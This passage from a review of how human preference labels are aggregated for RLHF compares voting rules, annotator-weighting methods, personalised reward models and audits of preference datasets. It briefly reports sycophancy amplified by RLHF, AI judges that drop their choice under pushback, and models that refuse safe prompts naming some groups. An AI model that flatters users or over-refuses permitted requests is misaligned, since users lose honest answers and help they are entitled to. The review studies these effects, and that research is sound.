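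A soft label keeps the split by recording the average of the votes, here 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Training on it gives the same result as training on all five labels separately, so the developer only has to keep the votes and doesn't need a new training method. Like any win rate, though, a soft label can't show whether people firmly disagree or are undecided.

Suppose 60% of all annotators would prefer A to B, and the same holds for many similar comparisons. With soft labels, the reward model scores A about 0.4 higher than B, however many people judge each comparison. With majority voting, the gap grows with the size of the panel. With five annotators, the majority picks A 68% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.8. With 101 annotators, it picks A 98% of the time, which gives a gap of 3.9. A developer who pays for bigger panels to be careful would end up with a reward model that scores a contested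 question as nearly settled.

With three or more responses, the two rules can also choose different winners. Suppose 51% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 44% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them C, B, A. Majority voting puts A first because it beats both B and C by 51 to 49, although 49% of people rank it last. Nobody ranks B last, and training on the raw labels puts it first because it has the highest Borda count. Halpern and colleagues point out that taking majorities before training amounts to using the Copeland rule, a voting method that counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins.

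### Estimating who is right

Both rules give everyone an equal vote, including someone who clicks at random. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed an alternative for patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates the answers and the observers' error rates together:

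1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses to estimate how often that person makes each kind of mistake.
3. Estimate the true labels again, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The guesses are probabilities, not firm verdicts. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out the third step, which in simpler notation is

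$$P(\text{true label is } k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(\text{label from annotator } m \mid k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the estimated share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_m$ is how often annotator $m$ gives a particular label when the true label is $k$.

Dawid–Skene works well when each item has a true label. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it with simulated annotators, some of them adversarial, and three to seven votes per item. It recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting did. Its advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points without adversarial annotators, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, a pattern that a majority vote can't correct. But these conditions were favorable, because the simulation guaranteed that every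 item had one true label and that annotators voted independently.

Preference labels often have no such truth behind them. Chance usually decides which response appears as A and which as B, so a single accuracy $p$ describes each annotator well enough. The method then gives that person's vote a weight of

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

An annotator with an estimated accuracy of 90% gets a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2, and one at 50% gets zero. Suppose one annotator likes short answers and most of the others like detailed ones. If she disagrees with the current guess on 60 of every 100 comparisons, the method estimates her accuracy at 40% and gives her a weight of about −0.4.

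Two annotators with weights of 2.2 disagree about a pair of responses, and a third annotator, whose weight is −0.4, sides with the one who chose the shorter response. A majority vote would pick the shorter response by two to one. Dawid–Skene gives the detailed response 2.2 and the shorter one 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Because the third annotator's weight is negative, her vote for the shorter response raises the probability that the detailed one is the "true" winner from 50% to 60%.

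Reversing her votes would make sense if she had confused the two buttons, but the method can't distinguish that mistake from a consistent preference for short answers. The reversed votes also push the next round of guesses further from her choices, which can lower her estimated accuracy again.

For labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", the full Dawid–Skene method estimates a separate error rate for each true label. This helps with a strict annotator, since the method can give less weight to her frequent "unsafe" labels without discounting her rare "safe" ones. But it can still treat legitimate disagreement as incompetence. In a test on safety labels, *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that Dawid–Skene estimated annotators to be right 78 to 83% of the time on items it labeled unsafe, but only 50 to 61% of the time on those it labeled safe.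 As a result, it shifted probability toward "unsafe" and erased the spread of opinion that soft labels are meant to keep.

A later method called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, so an annotator's estimated reliability falls less when they disagree with the others on a hard item. It still assumes that every item has one right answer.

That assumption is sound for questions whose answers don't depend on the annotators' opinions, such as whether a program passes its tests or which category a product belongs to. Even then, the annotators' mistakes should be mostly independent. Otherwise, Dawid–Skene could give its highest weights to people who secretly consult the same chatbot. For questions about tone, or about whether a chatbot should refuse a request, a soft label is safer.

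### Disputed posts and acceptable answers

No external standard determines whether a post is hateful or merely offensive. The HateXplain dataset contains 20,148 posts, each labeled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, annotators disagreed on 950 posts, and for 42.6% of these they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

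The researchers think people draw that line in different places. Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels, and the overlap between two annotators' highlights was about the same whether they chose different labels or the same one (0.59 and 0.57 on average, where 1 means identical words). This suggests that careless reading didn't cause the disagreements, although almost anyone would highlight the slur in a short post that contains one. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post are too few to distinguish different standards from noise.

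They then trained three versions of BERT, a small language model. One learned from majority votes and one from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs to make its prediction.

| | Majority vote | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
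| Accuracy on disputed posts labeled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to the training can recover what majority voting discards, and that the remedy has to come earlier, when people label the posts. The accuracy figures only weakly support this, because accuracy here means matching the majority label. On a post that split three annotators two to one, even one of the three picked at random would match that label only 67% of the time. A model that faithfully represented the dissenters would score lower. The researchers also point out that the third model merged its annotators again by averaging them. The drop in confidence is more informative. If a moderation system sends uncertain cases to a person, a model that is unsure about disputed posts is more useful than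 one that is confidently wrong.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to choosing a single winner at all. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. It could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. If a reward model learns to prefer one date, a chatbot trained with it may leave out the other.

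In one study, 20 Malaysians judged AI responses to prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses, and three randomly assigned participants marked each response as acceptable or not. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses. For one prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that discussed the tension between the national language and office habits. Keeping only the response with the most approvals would discard the second one.

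The researchers take the 79% as evidence that several valid interpretations exist side by side in Malaysian society. But participants accepted most of what they saw, 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each person had accepted each response at random with that probability, a response would have won majority approval with a probability of

$$0.65^3 + 3 \times 0.65^2 \times 0.35 \approx 0.72$$

The chance that at least two of a prompt's three responses do so is then about 80%, which would give about 86 of the 107 prompts. The study found 85. The result is similar if approval must be unanimous. Random answers would then give about 20 prompts with at least two such responses, and the study found 23.

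The same calculation shows that tie-breaking may explain another result. Picking one winner per prompt gave the response labeled A 57 wins, against 36 for B and 14 for C, even though B had slightly more approvals in total. But no response had a unique lead on 44 of the prompts. If the researchers broke ties in favor of the response listed first, random answers would have given A about 56 wins.

The participants weren't necessarily answering at random, and their written reasons are often coherent. The 79% shows that they found many responses acceptable, which a forced choice would have hidden, but it isn't evidence of distinct cultural views. Showing those would require enough people from each community to judge the same prompts, and the communities would have to accept different responses.

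### Finer scales

Muhumuza and colleagues suggest replacing the distinction between hateful and offensive with a scale of harm, perhaps from 1 to 5. Finer-grained answers also affect how much a developer can gain from more sophisticated ways of combining them. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 annotators in Thailand each answer the same 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings, on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers then used the answers of up to 20 annotators to predict how the other 19 had answered.

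One study compared a simple average, adjusted toward a typical distribution of answers, with a model that had learned from earlier questions. When the answers were reduced to two options, the model was hardly any better than the average. With five options, the model needed about 44% fewer people to match the average's performance, and with all eleven options it needed about 54% fewer.

Averaging ignores information in the answers that a trained model can use. To estimate what share of the public would answer 3 or more, averaging counts how many people in the sample did so, which treats a 2 the same as a −5. A trained model can learn that several 2s make higher answers more likely among people outside the sample. When there are only two options, the answers don't contain this extra information.

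This could save money for a company that keeps a regular panel and has enough past questions to train on. It would be less useful to a company whose annotators change often. The study also concerned survey questions, and people may use a fine scale less consistently when they rate long chatbot responses.

### Keeping annotators apart

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets whoever runs a system choose whose judgment it should follow. The researchers used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators, who also gave details such as their race, gender and politics. The researchers combined a language model with the kind of software that recommends films, and trained the combined model to predict each annotator's rating of a new comment, minimizing squared error.

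A moderator then sets the makeup of a jury, for example by reserving six of twelve seats for women. The system draws many juries that fit this description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of these averages. It also shows how often other such juries would have reached a different verdict, and the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict. The moderator can vary the jury by subject, for example by adding more women when a comment concerns women's rights.

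On average, the predictions were off from an individual's rating by 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gave one answer for everyone. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so individual differences mattered more than group membership. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

When moderators of online communities designed their own juries, 14% of verdicts differed from the standard model's. Some of that difference may come from the new software rather than the juries. The method also needs personal details about annotators and a good number of labels from each. The jurors never see the comment, since their responses are predicted, so a prediction of what a Black woman would say may be accurate without her having taken part in the decision.

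Variational preference learning (VPL) needs no demographic details. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, start with a handful of labels from one person. One network, the encoder, condenses them into a short list of numbers, $z$, that describes the person's tastes. The reward model then scores each response using both the text and $z$. Training maximizes

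$$\text{average of } \ln P(\text{label} \mid \text{responses}, z) \; - \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the person's other choices. The second penalizes estimates of $z$ that depart from a standard distribution, so that the encoder doesn't memorize individuals.

The researchers tested VPL on two simulated users, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who always chose the more honest. They removed every pair on which the two users agreed. Any single ranking of the remaining pairs must be right for one user and wrong for the other, so an ordinary reward model could hardly do better than 50%. It predicted 49.8% of choices, while VPL predicted 74.8%. The gap was smaller with four simulated users, who sometimes agreed. VPL predicted 61.5% of their choices and the ordinary model 53.5%.

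VPL still beat the ordinary model after the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels that described each user. It also requires some effort from users, who in these experiments had to answer two to eight questions from a fixed list before the model could adapt to them. Kim and Kim (2026) report in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when each person supplies few labels and the reward model is powerful, training can produce a model that makes no use of $z$ and treats everyone alike, as an ordinary reward model does. They reduce the problem by adding imaginary annotators with exactly opposite preferences.

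Personalization suits questions of style, but it is a poor choice when a response affects other people or when the user's preferred answer is false. Shirali and colleagues note that a single shared policy may be better where truth or safety matters more than taste.

MaxMin-RLHF produces a single shared model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, need to know which labels came from the same annotator, and they choose the number of groups in advance. The first stage resembles Dawid–Skene with several truths instead of one. It assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's labels, retrains each model on its own members, and repeats. The second stage trains the language model to

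$$\text{maximize} \; \min_u \left(\text{average reward for group } u\right) - \tau \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

At each step, the computer finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favor.

In the experiments, GPT-4 simulated annotators with conflicting tastes. With two groups of equal size, an ordinary reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, this accuracy fell to 42.0%, worse than chance. GPT-4 also compared the trained language models with the model they started from. By the second group's standards, models trained on the lopsided data won 45 to 46% of the time in three datasets, while MaxMin models won 56 to 60%.

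That comparison probably overstates MaxMin's advantage, because MaxMin appears to have learned from equal groups. Its advantage with the second group was only 2 to 8 points over an ordinary model trained on equal groups, which could be chance with 50 test prompts.

Training several reward models also takes more compute than training one, and a tiny group with extreme tastes could shift the model's behavior for everyone. The objective has a deeper flaw. Shirali and colleagues proved that preference labels give a well-defined ranking only for weighted sums of the groups' rewards, so the labels can't be used to determine which group is worst off.

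A developer could stop after the first stage and give each group its own reward model. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, with 60 simulated annotators who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The paper attributes the original gap to majority dominance, but each group had 20 annotators, so conflict between the groups may have mattered more than their size. Someone would still have to decide which group's reward model to use for a new user.

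### Whose labels count

Even when every annotator ranks all the options, the result depends on the rule for combining the rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three responses to a prompt.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
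|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C has the highest Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. In head-to-head votes, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The ranked pairs rule drops the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, which makes B the winner.

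Choosing a rule also means deciding how much each person's labels count. Dawid–Skene gives extra weight to people who agree with the emerging consensus, and MaxMin-RLHF gives it to the group with the lowest score. Giving every annotator an equal vote isn't neutral either, because the result depends on whom the company happened to recruit. Conitzer and colleagues suggest two options, both of which require someone to decide whom the system will affect. Annotators could be a representative sample of those people, selected the way some governments select citizens' assemblies, or those people could elect representatives.

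The moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study had to make this choice explicitly. The toxicity dataset's annotators were 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members, which would make them about a quarter White. Comparing the two panels' accuracy wouldn't show which was better, because measuring accuracy requires treating somebody's labels as correct.

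## What audits of preference data and trained models show

Researchers can look for lost or distorted values in a finished dataset, or train models on altered versions of it and compare the models' behavior. Many have used the conversations that Anthropic's annotators labeled in 2022, because the company published them and other developers have trained more than 200 models on them.

### Two audits of Anthropic's data

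In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to measure which human values the dataset contains. They drew up seven categories from papers in nine journals of philosophy, ethics and technology studies, and five researchers sorted 6,501 texts from the dataset by hand. Information seeking accounted for 37% of the texts, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, duty and accountability for 10%, civility and tolerance for 8%, empathy and well-being for 6% each, and justice and rights for 3%. Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will perform poorly in situations that call for the rarer values.

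The audit is useful evidence about which subjects came up, but not about which values the annotators rewarded, because its categories mostly describe what a conversation is about. A question about which branch of the US military is largest counts as wisdom or knowledge. A user's question about buying a slave counts as justice and rights, although the model replied only "Are you sure you want to do that?" A reward model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and the audit found hardly any. When the researchers trained a classifier to sort the whole dataset, it placed 1.76% of the chosen texts and 1.76% of the rejected ones under justice and rights. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each text, or about 100 words, and the two versions of a conversation are identical until the last reply, so it may often have processed the same words for both.

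The five researchers agreed closely on a trial set of 200 texts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, but their agreement doesn't show that the categories were right. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of a television violence study whose coders agreed well with each other, yet which put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action series about a Texas Ranger.

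For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness data, each ending in the response that annotators had chosen as the less harmful of two. Only 11.8% of these responses were what a developer would hope for, such as a refusal or an explanation of the danger. In 44.5%, the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The other 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

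All of those labels could be correct. An annotator who sees two harmful responses can only choose between them, and the label doesn't record that both were bad. The damage comes when developers treat the preferred response as a good one. Chehbouni and colleagues did this in the first stage of their experiments, where they followed a standard recipe and trained a model to imitate the preferred responses before starting DPO.

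The researchers trained three small, older models that had not undergone extensive safety training. GPT-2 refused almost nothing after training on the helpfulness data alone. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts and 34% of safe ones. These figures probably include some replies where the model was confused rather than refusing, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the model's outputs, sometimes in an apology for not understanding the question.

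Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. The researchers took prompts about discrimination and changed only the group. GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Words like "young" were more common in Anthropic's helpfulness data, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness data. Anthropic had collected the two kinds of data in separate tasks, and people wrote about different groups in each, so the model learned to treat some group names as signs of a dangerous request.

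Deleting every prompt with an identity term reduced refusals of safe prompts for two of the three models, from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT. For Pythia, these refusals rose by one percentage point. All three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the improvement may come from a general drop in refusals.

### How many labels are wrong

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each in a different random order, to look for errors. In about 25% of the training pairs, the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though all of them had been trained to prefer the other one. The researchers then had GPT-4 judge pairs that the models had not trained on. Its choice matched the original label in 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models' scores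 most strongly supported that label, and in 16.4% of the 500 where the scores most strongly contradicted it.

Many other pairs were close to a tie. In one, a user wanted a running routine, and both responses just asked what kind. Reward models trained only on such pairs did no better than guessing. Those trained on the most disputed fifth of the labels did worse than guessing, and they improved when the researchers reversed the labels.

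In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed the 25% of Anthropic's labels that conflicted with a model's, and a language model trained on the revised labels improved more than one trained on the original labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that a reward model trained only on the clearest pairs gave better results in RLHF than one trained on all the pairs.

These experiments change the labels but not the responses, so they are good evidence that disputed labels lower a model's score on the usual tests. They are weaker evidence that a quarter of the labels are mistakes, because some of the reversed votes may have been a minority's sincere preferences, as with Dawid–Skene. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to clean the test data for their analysis, so a model could score higher simply by agreeing more with GPT-4.

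### What newer datasets changed

Newer projects have tried to improve how preference data is collected. Community Alignment, described earlier, made the responses more diverse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave annotators more information and tools. In one experiment, the same annotators labeled three similar sets of comparisons. When they saw only the conversation and two responses, their labels raised the reward model's benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needed, and it was largest when they could use search engines and advanced AI models.

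This isolates the effect of the annotators' information fairly well, because the annotators stayed the same. But the items differed, and reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment already varied by up to 0.6 points, nearly as much as the difference between the first two gains.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) instead measured the benefit of collecting more than one label per comparison. Three annotators independently judged which of two chatbot responses was more engaging. Reward models trained on single labels, or on all the labels including contradictory ones, still did well on test pairs where annotators agreed. This supports the long-standing idea that a model can average out the noise in cheap labels. But because the test left out pairs where annotators disagreed, it doesn't show whether the models also learned what dissenting annotators valued.

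### Changing the people, the scale and the aggregation

The most complete attempt to compare these influences is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. An AI model without safety training wrote the responses, sometimes under instructions to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. Each participant rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

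Men rated the responses as "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, so if 40% of women called a response toxic, about 35% of men would. Conservative participants had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

The researchers then trained seven small language models on different versions of the ratings, changing one thing at a time. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's responses for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each response as emotionally aware or not. The table gives the average differences across the seven models.

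| What changed | Comparison | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| People | Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
| People | Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| People | White participants' instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Rating scale | Five points instead of two | Toxicity 0.044 lower |
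| Aggregation | All ratings instead of the majority's | Toxicity 0.084 lower |
| Aggregation | All ratings instead of unanimous ones only | Toxicity 0.203 lower |
| Training | DPO instead of GRPO, another training method | Toxicity 0.139 lower, emotional awareness 0.055 higher |

The comparisons between groups do a good job of isolating the effect of who gave the ratings, because they drew on the same pool of responses and used equal numbers of ratings from each group. All three differences were statistically significant. Black and conservative participants had given the responses higher marks for emotional awareness, so they may have had a different idea of what it means. The results therefore don't show that these participants taught the models to be less emotionally aware. Two experts checked 50 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and agreed with 85% of them, but nobody asked the groups to judge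 the finished models.

To test the effect of the rating scale, Ali and colleagues converted the original five-point ratings into three or two categories. This isolates the effect of how much detail the dataset keeps, but it can't show how people would have answered if they had seen only two options. The two-point version also left out neutral ratings, so it had less data.

Ali and colleagues report that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 compared with 0.158). But averaging the ratings, which doesn't preserve disagreement, worked nearly as well, with a reduction of 0.229. Majority voting seems to have been a poor fit for these data. Each response had about three ratings on a five-point scale, and the researchers broke ties at random. If each of three ratings were equally likely to be any of the five options, all three would differ 48% of the time,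 and the "majority" would be a random pick. Using one rating per response, chosen without regard to the others, reduced toxicity by 0.146, almost as much as majority voting.

The unanimous ratings produced the smallest reduction, 0.039. Participants disagreed at least slightly about 85% of the 1,761 responses, so only about 260 had unanimous ratings. The small size of this dataset, rather than the loss of minority views, could explain much of the result.

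The gap between DPO and GRPO is large, but GRPO's disadvantage may be specific to this kind of data. DPO can learn directly from the responses that participants rated, whereas GRPO has a model write new responses that the participants never saw.

When judgments were split into criteria, training on toxicity ratings alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, while training on toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together lowered it by 0.159, about a third less. Emotional awareness rose by 0.068 with toxicity ratings alone and by 0.084 with both, a small difference that might be due to chance.

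### Changing how the work is divided

None of these comparisons changes how the work is divided while keeping the people and items the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) come closest in *Annotation Sensitivity*, although they studied labels for tweets, not preferences between responses. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task. All five versions used the same 3,000 tweets and asked whether they contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language.

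| How annotators answered | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offense first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate for all tweets, then offense for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offense for all tweets, then hate for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators labeled the fewest tweets as hateful or offensive when both questions were on one screen, perhaps because they felt finished after ticking one box. When they answered one question for all their tweets and then went back through for the other, they said yes less often to whichever question came second. The researchers suspect fatigue, which is one reason to keep tasks short, as Kraus and Kroll also recommend.

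The difference carried over into trained models. Kern and colleagues trained small language models on each version and compared their predictions for new tweets. For offensive language, models trained on different split versions agreed closely with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.86 and 0.90. Their agreement with the model trained on the one-screen version was only 0.68 to 0.75. The models showed no such pattern for hate speech. Neither approach is clearly right, since nobody has a true count of offensive tweets.

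Random assignment makes this good evidence that the layout of a task can change what a model learns. But the same person always answered both questions, so the experiment can't show what happens when a company gives each question to a different person. Nobody appears to have tested that for chatbots, which would require randomly assigning annotators to judge the same conversations either whole or in pieces, then training a language model on each set of labels.

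### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Researchers know much more about random errors, which are easy to simulate. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, introduced errors into its labels and trained smaller language models on them. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the trained model's win rate against the model it started from by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still won more often than it lost.

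The results were similar whether the errors were completely random, more common on close comparisons, or due to an imprecise reward model. The experiment covers only noise, not a bias that most annotators share or a group with different values.

Reward models seem even more robust to labeling errors. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that their accuracy hardly changed until 30 to 40% of labels were wrong, although their confidence drifted toward 50%. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts both results, since random errors shrink the better response's score advantage without reversing it, and accuracy depends only on which response scores higher.

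The effect of labeling errors also depends on the reward model. In simulations for *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Bradley–Terry models performed best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but models that treat the task as ordinary classification worsened less as errors increased.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how wrong labels affected two reward models trained on Anthropic's data. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 points, which few developers would notice. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were wrong in the smaller model's training data, and when 33% were wrong in the larger model's. The much bigger reward models that companies use may therefore be less affected by wrong labels.

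Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' findings that their reward models learned almost nothing from near-ties and that reversing the most disputed labels helped. Annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, so how much harm those mistakes do depends on which result is right.

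### Length, confidence and agreement

A reward model can learn biases from annotators, such as favoring long answers, but some of its biases have another source. With the original labels, the smaller of Wu's reward models gave slightly higher scores to longer responses, with a correlation of 0.16. The correlation rose to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were reversed. Reversing half of them removed all information about what annotators preferred, yet the model's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length, which can't have come from the annotators. Noisy labels seem to give the network's default patterns more influence over its scores.

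Confidence is harder to separate from other qualities. In the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved more wrong answers after RLHF. The trained model's answers may have been more confident in tone, better argued or more clearly organized, and approval rates alone can't show which of these qualities people rewarded.

Training can make a model agree with users more. According to Wu, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that RLHF can amplify flattery and agreement when annotators' labels are biased. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings in 2025 suggests the same.

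Replacing people with AI judges may not help. Wu asked AI models to choose between two responses, then told them to reconsider because the response they had rejected was much better. Among 13 models, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time. Nobody normally argues with AI judges while they label data, so this doesn't prove that their labels favor agreement, but it does mean that a hint in the instructions about the developer's opinion could sway them.

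### Whether benchmark accuracy can detect a lost value

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it picks the response that people preferred. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on every subject, then loses everything it had learned about justice and rights, so its accuracy on those pairs falls to 50%. Obi and colleagues counted by hand and found that such pairs make up about 3% of the data, so overall accuracy would fall by about 0.8 points. That is less than the roughly 0.9 points by which chance alone can move the score in either direction on a test set the size of Anthropic's, which has 8,552 pairs.

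Accuracy can even improve when a model loses a value that some annotators hold. If 70% of annotators prefer blunt answers and 30% prefer gentle ones, a model that always sides with the majority matches 70% of their labels. A model that sides with each group in proportion to its size matches only 58%. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models tend to score pairs that divide annotators much like pairs they agree on, and an accuracy test gives developers no reason to change that.

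A reward model's own scores also don't reveal that its training labels were bad. Wu used reward models trained on corrupted labels to pick the best of up to 64 responses. When half the labels had been reversed, the chosen responses were no better than random picks, as scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. But the corrupted model's scores for its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

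Testing each subject separately would work better. On 100 pairs about justice and rights, a fall from 75% to 50% would be far larger than the 9 or 10 points that chance might explain. A developer could also test each group of annotators separately, provided the dataset records who gave each label. Somebody would still have to choose the subjects, and a value that nobody listed could disappear without affecting the scores.

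## Asking people for reasons and principles instead of isolated choices

A developer who doesn't know which values to test for can ask people what matters to them. Several projects have tried this by having one person or group make more of the whole judgment, instead of only choosing between A and B.

### Judging the considerations behind an answer

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such a method with 15 people in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, but only five of them, all computer science graduate students, worked on how a chatbot should behave. The other ten used the same software for philosophy or poetry. Each of the five took one contested request, spent about ten minutes ranking four responses to it, then described the ideal response and the factors an assistant should get right.

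Next, the students spent about 35 minutes on a tree of decisions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written for the request. The first decision was what the user wanted, and the second was what problems helping could cause. Later ones covered whether to answer and how. The trees for this task averaged 173 decisions and 394 possible responses. Students marked paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, then said whether their views had changed.

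| Request | Ideal response after ranking | After the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Why skin-whitening products are popular in some Asian countries | Say that they promote a harmful beauty standard | Give the history and market context, then ask what the user wants to explore |
| Whether homosexuality is a sin | Ask which religious tradition the user means | Same, plus a neutral overview as a second ideal response |
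| How to cheat on an exam | Refuse and name the consequences | Also ask why, and offer help with the exam |
| Polishing an essay that praises colonization | Refuse and correct the history | Still refuse, with an added reason |
| A blog title about beating cancer with cow urine | Warn that the evidence is inconclusive, while respecting the user's beliefs | Same, with three more factors to consider |

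Ye and colleagues counted two of the five as having changed their ideal response (the first two rows). The other changes would be hard to detect in a ranking. For example, the student with the colonization essay considered allowing the request as a class exercise, then decided that people would learn to use that excuse for anything. A preference label for refusal would have been the same before and after, but a developer can use the new reason to decide how to treat similar requests.

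The design doesn't separate reflection from persuasion. Everyone ranked first and used the tree second, and no control group spent the extra 35 minutes thinking alone. An AI model wrote all the considerations, following guidance that the researchers worked out with a single alignment researcher. The interviewer also read students' earlier answers back to them, which may have encouraged them to add something. Two students ended up less confident, which looks more like reflection than persuasion, but five people are too few to settle it. A better test would randomly assign people to trees that emphasize different considerations. If their final answers followed the emphasis of their tree, the material would be persuading them.

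### Asking a crowd for criteria

The five requests came from a much larger OpenAI project, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes. About 1,000 people from 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them from the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person saw up to 20 AI-written prompts on contested subjects and ranked four responses to each. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. The ratings give some idea of how much each person cares about each criterion.

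AI classifiers removed unusable criteria, such as one that required the model to be neutral and also take a side. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained. The full dataset contains all of them, and a shorter version contains up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

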